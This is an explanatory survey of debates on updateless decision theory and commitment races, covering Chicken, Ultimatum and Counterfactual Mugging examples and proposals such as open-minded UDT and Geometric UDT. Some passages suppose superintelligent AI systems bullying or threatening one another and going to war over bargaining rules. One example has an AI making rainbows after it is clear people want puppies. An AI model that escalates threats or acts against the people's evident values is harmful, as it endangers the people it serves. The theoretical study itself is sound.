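The commenter suggested that an agent playing Chicken should first propose a coin toss. If the other driver, the bully, has committed to going straight, the agent should also go straight with some probability r, high enough that the bully would have done better accepting the toss. With the payoffs used earlier, the bully expects (1 − r) × 1 + r × (−10) = 1 − 11r. This is below the 0 expected from the coin toss when r is above 1/11, or about 9%. At r = 0.1, the bully expects −0.1, and the agent expects 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9, compared with −1 from yielding.

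Punishing a bully therefore lowers the agent's payoff by 0.9, while deterring one raises it by 1. The policy is better than always yielding if it makes more than 47% of would-be bullies accept the coin toss. A commitment to always go straight is worthwhile only if more than 82% of opponents yield. The milder policy leaves much more room for error about other drivers, but the agent still has to judge from its prior whether enough of them will back down.

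Yudkowsky had recommended the same method in the comments on *The Commitment Races problem*. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the second player threatens to reject anything below $6, and Yudkowsky, the proposer, thinks $5 is fair. He would offer the $6 with a probability just under 5/6, so that the second player gets slightly less than $5 on average. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* noted that this also works against a rock with "$9" painted on it. Giving in with a probability just under 5/9 leaves the rock with less than $5 on average. Another commenter there still doubted that this method, together with updatelessness, would prevent threats.

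Soto objects that the other player can use the same method. If the other player thinks $6 is fair, it can punish Yudkowsky for insisting on $5, and punish him more the further his figure is from its own. Whether it makes sense to punish or give in depends on which the other player is likely to do, so the choice again depends on the prior.

Yudkowsky denied that smart agents would compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other. If an opponent tried this to get $9, he would refuse to accept the remaining $1, adding "sucks to be them". Soto answered that it also sucks to be the player who lost the $1. He accepted that superintelligences could follow Yudkowsky's policy, but asked why most of them would. A young superintelligence might decide to be stubborn because it thought that most others were simulating it and would adapt to whatever it did.

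In the same discussion, Dai said he had thought about commitment races on and off since 2009 and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about this one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed there was a structural problem he didn't know how to solve, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution should have. This concession is substantial because Soto was asking for a reason to expect that superintelligences will find and share such a solution.

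Under Soto's post, the commenter described programs that could handle some disagreement about fairness. Alice's program first looks for a joint plan that both sides consider best. If there isn't one, it keeps Bob's expected payoff slightly below what he would get under the plan Alice considers best, and within that limit does as well as it can for her. Bob's program does the same in reverse.

Suppose Alice wants a fair coin toss, while Bob wants a weighted one that lets him go straight 60% of the time. Bob's version is worth 0.2 to him and −0.2 to Alice. If both programs fall back on punishment, Bob gets at best slightly less than 0 and Alice at best slightly less than −0.2, so each would have done better to accept the other's coin. But if they can keep the punishments this small, both lose far less than in a crash, where each loses 10.

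*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligence could resist the other side's influence by making its own commitment before simulating that side. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The author kept a similar hope, though, thinking the proposal might still stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

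Kokotajlo thought that defences against exploitation could also change the incentives, because bullying wastes resources and starts fights if most agents resist it. A commenter objected that potential bullies might refuse to consider this, for fear of losing bargaining power, and adopt a rigid rule against compromise. Kokotajlo remained fairly optimistic and expected AI systems to handle such conflicts better than humans do, although the problem was one of his top priorities. Dai was less hopeful, because humans often give in to threats and AI systems may learn from them to do the same.

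Soto and the commenter did not end up agreeing on how much this matters. The commenter wanted a decision theory for which no information is hazardous. Soto replied that only complete updatelessness achieves this, and that it gives up too much, though some methods might be safe enough in practice given what we already believe. No method can work for every prior. As the commenter noted, an agent that takes each success of a rule as evidence that the rule will fail next time gets further from the truth the more it observes. Soto was asking which priors real superintelligences are likely to have.

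In their last message, which Soto did not answer, the commenter argued that updateless agents should do at least as well as updateful ones, since they can choose an updateful policy whenever that looks best. This is true if we judge by the agent's own prior, but Soto worries that the prior may be wrong.

### Whether two fixed programs can race

One commenter doubted that updateless agents could have a commitment race. If each agent is a fixed algorithm, its decision is settled from the start and its calculation only reveals that decision, so neither agent decides first, even if one finishes calculating sooner.

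Soto agreed that there is a mathematical fact about what each algorithm will return. But the agents don't know it while they are deciding, so they are logically uncertain about each other's choices and even their own. If an agent believes the other's action is independent of its own, it has no reason to race. It may instead believe that going straight makes the other more likely to yield, perhaps because the other is simulating it, if only roughly.

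Such beliefs can also affect how an agent thinks. It might decide not to simulate another agent because it expects that agent to notice and respond aggressively. It then goes first in Kokotajlo's sense, because it has thought less.

Another commenter pointed out that commitments help only if others can predict them better than chance, and that an agent can make itself unpredictable, for example with a quantum source of random numbers. This would make the agent harder to exploit, but an unpredictable agent can't deter anyone either. A similar suggestion on *The Commitment Races problem* was to wear a blindfold in Chicken, so that the other driver gains nothing by visibly throwing out the steering wheel. But the drivers still crash if both throw out their wheels because each thinks the other probably isn't blindfolded.

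### Other ways to describe the problem

One commenter thought the difficulty came from wanting a decision theory to handle many players as neatly as it handles one, rather than from updatelessness. This may be impossible except in very simple situations. Soto agreed that the obstacle lies in game theory, at least as people currently model it. He added that practical solutions suited to our actual situation might nearly eliminate the problem, though he wasn't sure he was that optimistic.

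The commenter who replied to Soto's note on slow-learning policy selection also questioned whether there is a trade-off between updating and not updating. The commenter argued that what matters is the order in which an agent does its computations. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent first decides to take only one box, and can then immediately apply this policy to what it knows about the predictor. On this view, an updateful agent fails because it stops following the shared policy once it knows what is in the box.

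This works because the predictor is a fixed program that rewards a known policy. In Chicken, the agent would still have to choose its policy before using what it knows about the other driver, and a bad prior could lead it to choose badly.

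## Proposals for revising the prior, 2023 to 2025

Soto worried mainly about agents that freeze a bad prior. Seven months before his post, Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed a way for an updateless agent to correct one kind of mistake in its prior, the omission of a possibility, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023).

Awareness growth happens when an agent thinks of something its prior did not cover, as when a player discovers a rule halfway through a board game. Updating on evidence can't deal with this. If an agent starts out certain that either X or Y is true, no evidence will make it less certain, so a newly conceived Z keeps a probability of zero. The agent needs a new prior that includes Z. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior and consistent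 with what it has already done. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps its old plan, even if the new rule forbids a move in that plan.

### Chicken with a crazy driver

In the main example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. She gets 0 if only she goes straight, −1 if only she yields, and −10 in a crash. A normal predictor yields to anyone who would go straight regardless, and goes straight against anyone who would yield. Alice has thought only of normal predictors, so she plans to go straight whatever happens. Then the predictor goes straight, which her prior had ruled out. She then considers that some predictors may be "crazy" and go straight no matter what.

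Let p be the probability she should have initially given to the predictor being crazy. Going straight whatever the predictor does is worth −10p, since only a crazy predictor will crash into her. Yielding when the predictor goes straight is worth −1, because both kinds will then go straight. She should therefore yield if p is above 10%. For example, if she thinks she should have considered the two kinds equally likely, the values are −5 and −1, so she yields.

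The case p = 5% shows how this differs from updating. Going straight regardless is now worth −0.5, so Alice goes straight, even though only a crazy predictor would have done this against her policy and she is certain to crash. An updateful agent would yield here whatever p was. Alice has revised her view of what could have happened, but she still judges her policy by how it does across all the possibilities.

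When p is above 10%, open-mindedness lets a normal predictor exploit Alice. The predictor can foresee that she will yield once she has thought of crazy predictors, so it goes straight to make her think of them. She gets −1, though the same driver would have yielded to a closed-minded Alice. Macé and colleagues also define a version of open-mindedness that refuses to revise its policy where this would let others exploit it, but an Alice who uses this version crashes into every crazy predictor. They show that no rule can always be both unexploitable and optimal according to the revised prior, and they prefer optimality.

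Kokotajlo objected in the comments that this brings back commitment races. If agents know that others will revise their priors in response to unexpected behaviour, each has a reason to commit to something unexpected first. Clifton replied that if Alice had known about crazy predictors all along, she would also have yielded, and normal predictors would have exploited her too. Open-mindedness therefore leaves her no worse off than full awareness would, and it lets her keep thinking when she might otherwise have locked in a poor prior. Clifton's reply shows that Alice isn't making a mistake by her own revised standards, but the race Kokotajlo describes can still happen.

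The result also depends on p, which the proposal takes as an input. Reverse Bayesianism, a popular rule for awareness growth, preserves the relative odds of the possibilities an agent already knew about, but it doesn't fix the probability of the new one. Two open-minded agents who set p at 5% and 50% will behave differently. Soto's free parameter is now the set of principles an agent uses to construct a better prior, rather than the prior it started with.

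Soto objected in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that such partial commitments leave the trade-off in place, though he noted that others disagreed. Clifton later defended the proposal as a norm in a comment under the post. If an agent knows of specific reasons why staying open-minded could hurt it, such as others who would punish it, and finds them likely enough, the norm itself can imply that it should stop. If it knows of no such reasons, it would be arbitrary to assume that staying open-minded is harmful. This is sensible advice for a single agent, but it doesn't show that agents with different priors will coordinate, because they will disagree about which reasons are likely enough.

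### Paying the same mugger every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), which credits conversations with Soto, starts from a repeated version of Counterfactual Mugging. Omega returns every week, and every offer depends on the same coin toss. At Soto's stakes, a policy of paying still has an expected value under the prior of $450 a week, or $23,400 over a year. But if the coin landed heads, after a year the agent has paid $5,200 and received nothing, and it will keep paying as long as Omega keeps asking.

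Several commenters said they would happily pay, and one compared the case to a single mugging with a recurring charge. Demski conceded that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition, and came to prefer another example from the same post.

In that example, the agent's prior includes a Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone with an updateful policy. If the prior gives this world a 50% chance, a policy of paying Omega on Earth is worth half of $450, so refusing is better if the lizards' reward exceeds $450. At a 1% chance, the reward has to exceed $44,550. The agent will keep refusing no matter how much evidence it collects that it lives on Earth, because it doesn't update on that evidence.

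Demski concludes that the usual claim about UDT, that it pays in Counterfactual Mugging, relies on the hidden assumption that the agent has been given a prior that matches the problem. A real agent has to learn what problem it faces. To do that it needs a broad prior, which will contain many strange worlds like this one.

One commenter pointed out that updateful agents have a similar problem, since they might avoid apples all their lives in case a god rewards this after death. Demski replied that UDT has that problem as well as its own, and that the remedies available to updateful agents don't help with lizards. Another commenter expected lizards who reward a policy to be offset by others who punish it. Demski admitted overstating the danger but doubted that everything would cancel out.

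A possible remedy, which Demski calls Eventual Learning, is for the agent to use a prior that lags behind its current beliefs but keeps updating. If the lag is ten weeks, the agent pays Omega ten times, loses $1,000 in the heads world, and stops. It would have gained $10,000 in the tails world, so the policy's expected value under the original prior is $4,500. Demski offers this mainly to show what UDT lacks, and doesn't insist on it as a rule of rationality. Someone still has to choose the lag, as in Soto's slow-learning policy selection.

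A stricter condition would keep UDT unchanged and require a prior whose recommendations eventually agree with those of every later, better-informed prior. Nobody knows whether a prior can satisfy this and still be broad enough to learn from.

Demski also suggests thinking of UDT as a bargain between the different worlds the agent might be in. An agent that maximises an average will accept a good trade any number of times, whereas a bargain may limit how much one world gives up for another. Suppose the agent starts with $500 and Omega comes five times. Under the Nash bargaining solution, with a fallback of zero in both worlds, it should maximise the product of its final wealth in the two worlds. Demski's prize is $10,000, but Soto's stakes lead to the same choice:

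| Payments | Wealth if tails | Wealth if heads | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $1,500 | $400 | $950 | 600,000 |
| 2 | $2,500 | $300 | $1,400 | 750,000 |
| 3 | $3,500 | $200 | $1,850 | 700,000 |
| 4 | $4,500 | $100 | $2,300 | 450,000 |
| 5 | $5,500 | $0 | $2,750 | 0 |

The average favours paying all five times, while the product favours paying twice. Demski calls the analysis hand-wavy, and the result depends heavily on the fallback of zero. If the heads world kept its $500 when no deal was made, it would gain nothing from agreeing to any payment. Demski therefore imagines the payments as part of a larger bargain that also benefits that world.

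Much of the post is a dialogue with a critic who holds that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. Demski answers with a thought experiment about building an AI that uses UDT. The designers would like to give it the human prior, but they can't tell which of two candidates is the right one. They would want the AI to find out rather than act forever on a 50–50 mixture. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse. Clifton commented that the 2023 proposal was also meant to allow revision through this sort of philosophical reflection.

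A commenter who argued along Soto's lines replied that an agent can't tell in advance which updates are safe. Others could punish it for updating on which prior it endorses, as they could for any other update. Demski was willing to assume this wouldn't happen in order to get clean results, provided the theory still behaved fairly sensibly when the assumption failed. Demski also thought that an agent could get some of both benefits by accepting Omega's offer only some of the time. The commenter answered that each decision still forces the same choice, and Demski saw no conflict between the two views. In the table above, paying twice earns the agent $2,000 in the tails world and limits its loss in the heads world to $200, but someone still has to decide that it should pay twice.

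A later LessWrong review of the post agreed that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn. The reviewer favored being updateless about physics while learning about logic, much like the commenter who told Soto that this was the natural division. The reviewer expected this approach to imply something like Eventual Learning but had not yet proved it.

### When an agent would keep its decision theory

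The critic in Demski's dialogue also claims that any agent that updates will want to rewrite itself to be updateless. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that UDT agents wouldn't want to rewrite themselves too. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues sketched proofs that, under certain assumptions, they wouldn't.

The simplest result concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. The result assumes fairness, meaning that the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. Under fairness, both have the same expected payoff, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that makes all its decisions in one step has no later decisions to trust.

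UDT 1.0, the original form, chooses one action at a time. This is more realistic, but it can leave the agent with the smaller prize, as in Dai's example with $10 and $20. Such an agent might well want to modify itself, so the second result excludes these cases by assumption. It assumes that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when considered separately.

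A third result replaces this with several weaker assumptions. Each self-modification can change only one action. The agent knows its decision rule but needn't know what the rule will recommend. But it must expect its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option it could pick now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

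Fairness may also be hard to satisfy. A commenter on Demski's 2024 post argued that a decision made now and the same decision made much later can be correlated with different things. For example, a person who programs an AI to take some action probably decides as other people would, while a superintelligence that faces the choice a thousand years later probably decides as other superintelligences would. Demski agreed that ruling this out is a big assumption, but expected any such proof to need a similar one.

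Most of these assumptions constrain the agent's prior, but none requires it to be accurate. In the earlier game of Chicken, a driver who is 90% sure the other will yield can satisfy all the assumptions, keep its decision theory, and crash into another driver just like it. The results take Soto's free parameter as given.

*Understanding Trust* deals with bad priors in a separate, more speculative part. It calls the prior of an agent that hasn't yet had time to think "terrible", and uses a variant of Counterfactual Mugging to show how such an agent might cope. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega imagines only what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay only if it is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten tosses the estimate is 11/12,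 so the agent refuses. But if Omega averages the agent's response over all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which tosses it saw.

The agent should use whatever Omega holds fixed, as with the auxiliary bit in *Doubts about Updatelessness*. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat its early mathematical beliefs in the same way, and act as if it had updated whenever that benefits it. They don't yet know how to do this. Even if they did, the agent would need to know how others reason about it. The rules of the mugging specify this, but an opponent in Chicken may conceal it.

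### A fairer prior

Demski returned to bargaining in *Geometric UDT* (2025), this time with a definite proposal. The motivating case is an AI that must learn whether people value puppies or rainbows, and initially considers each equally likely. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Finding out which they value and then making it is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth 50, so UDT learns what people value without needing a special rule.

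The trouble starts if people's values extend to other possible worlds. Suppose that people who value puppies also want there to be puppies in the world where people would have valued rainbows, and the reverse. The payoffs become:

| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
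| Make what people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

UDT now always makes rainbows, even after it has become obvious that people want puppies.

Geometric UDT changes what the agent maximises. It starts from a fallback, which is the policy an updateful agent would follow. For each hypothesis, it works out how much better a policy would do than the fallback if that hypothesis were true, and it chooses the policy with the largest product of these gains. No hypothesis may end up worse off than under the fallback. In the example, neither can gain unless the other loses, so the AI can do no better than make what people value. (By these numbers it could equally well do the reverse and make puppies for people who value rainbows. If people cared even slightly more about their own world, only the intended policy would qualify.)

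The chosen policy is still the best one according to some prior, so the agent remains updateless. Demski calls this the agent's "fair" prior, as opposed to the "honest" prior that describes what the agent believes.

A commenter thought that always making rainbows was correct, because if people don't mind which world gets what, the AI should make whatever takes fewer resources. Demski answered that people want the AI to serve their true values, whatever these are, and that Geometric UDT is a good way to ensure this. However, Geometric UDT guarantees only that people do at least as well as they would with an updateful AI. If they value rainbows, always making rainbows would have given them 200 instead of 100.

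The proposal also fails when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the product can't rise above zero. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer even those improvements for other hypotheses that leave this pair unaffected. If every hypothesis has an opposite, which Demski expects to be common with machine learning, no improvement on the fallback is possible. Demski suggests bargaining only within a coalition of hypotheses that almost certainly includes the true human values.

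The free parameter is now partly how the agent divides its prior into hypotheses, as Counterfactual Mugging shows. An agent that treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses refuses to pay, because paying leaves the heads world worse off than it would be under the fallback. If it instead treats "Omega has tossed a fair coin" as one hypothesis, it pays, because paying gains $450. The agent's choice also depends on the bargaining rule, and Demski chose Nash's mostly out of habit. In Kokotajlo's story, two AI systems went to war because one had adopted Nash's solution and the other a rival solution.

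LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference entry that Demski last edited in May 2026, lists no later proposal of this kind.

### Updating after all

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* questions whether agents should defer to early beliefs at all. Reasonable agents with different priors usually come to agree as they learn, so a poor prior is tolerable. An updateless agent loses this protection, and if it is updateless about logic too, it may follow a foolish strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. The author spent a week asking updateless decision theorists how far back an agent's commitments should reach and found no agreement, with some choosing a point before the agent existed.

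The post instead proposes an evidential agent that uses everything it currently knows to decide how its future self should act. This agent would do well in Newcomb-like problems it had foreseen. But if it can rewrite itself from the moment of its creation, it may do so while it knows almost nothing, and end up with the same problems as UDT. A suitably cautious prior might make nearly every commitment look bad until the agent was wise enough to judge. The author would welcome such a prior but doesn't know how to construct one, and without it, an agent's commitments depend on when it is first able to make them.

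*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) goes further and defends evidential agents that update even on the fact that they exist and are in a particular situation. Critics object that such agents bet badly. Suppose an agent gives a mathematical statement a 50% chance, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that it is true. Updating gives odds of 99 to 1. But if the agent has many copies and treats its choice as evidence of theirs, it also notices that 99 times as many copies will see this report if the statement is true, so it bets as if the odds were 9,801 to 1, a probability of 99.99%. An updateless agent counts the copies but doesn't update, and gets the sensible 99%. The defence is that it would be ad hoc to change one's beliefs about the world to suit one's theory of how to act. Clifton doubts that the updateful agent's bet is clearly worse than judging everything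 by the prior, and is drawn to theories that evaluate actions through counterfactuals and still update.

An agent that updates on everything doesn't need to choose what to ignore, so this approach removes Soto's free parameter, but it also gives up all the strategic benefits of updatelessness. A commenter on the post doubted that agents would accept that loss for long. An agent has a reason to make itself updateless now if it expects its future self to have more computing power but to care about different things after updating. It would then have to decide which beliefs to freeze.
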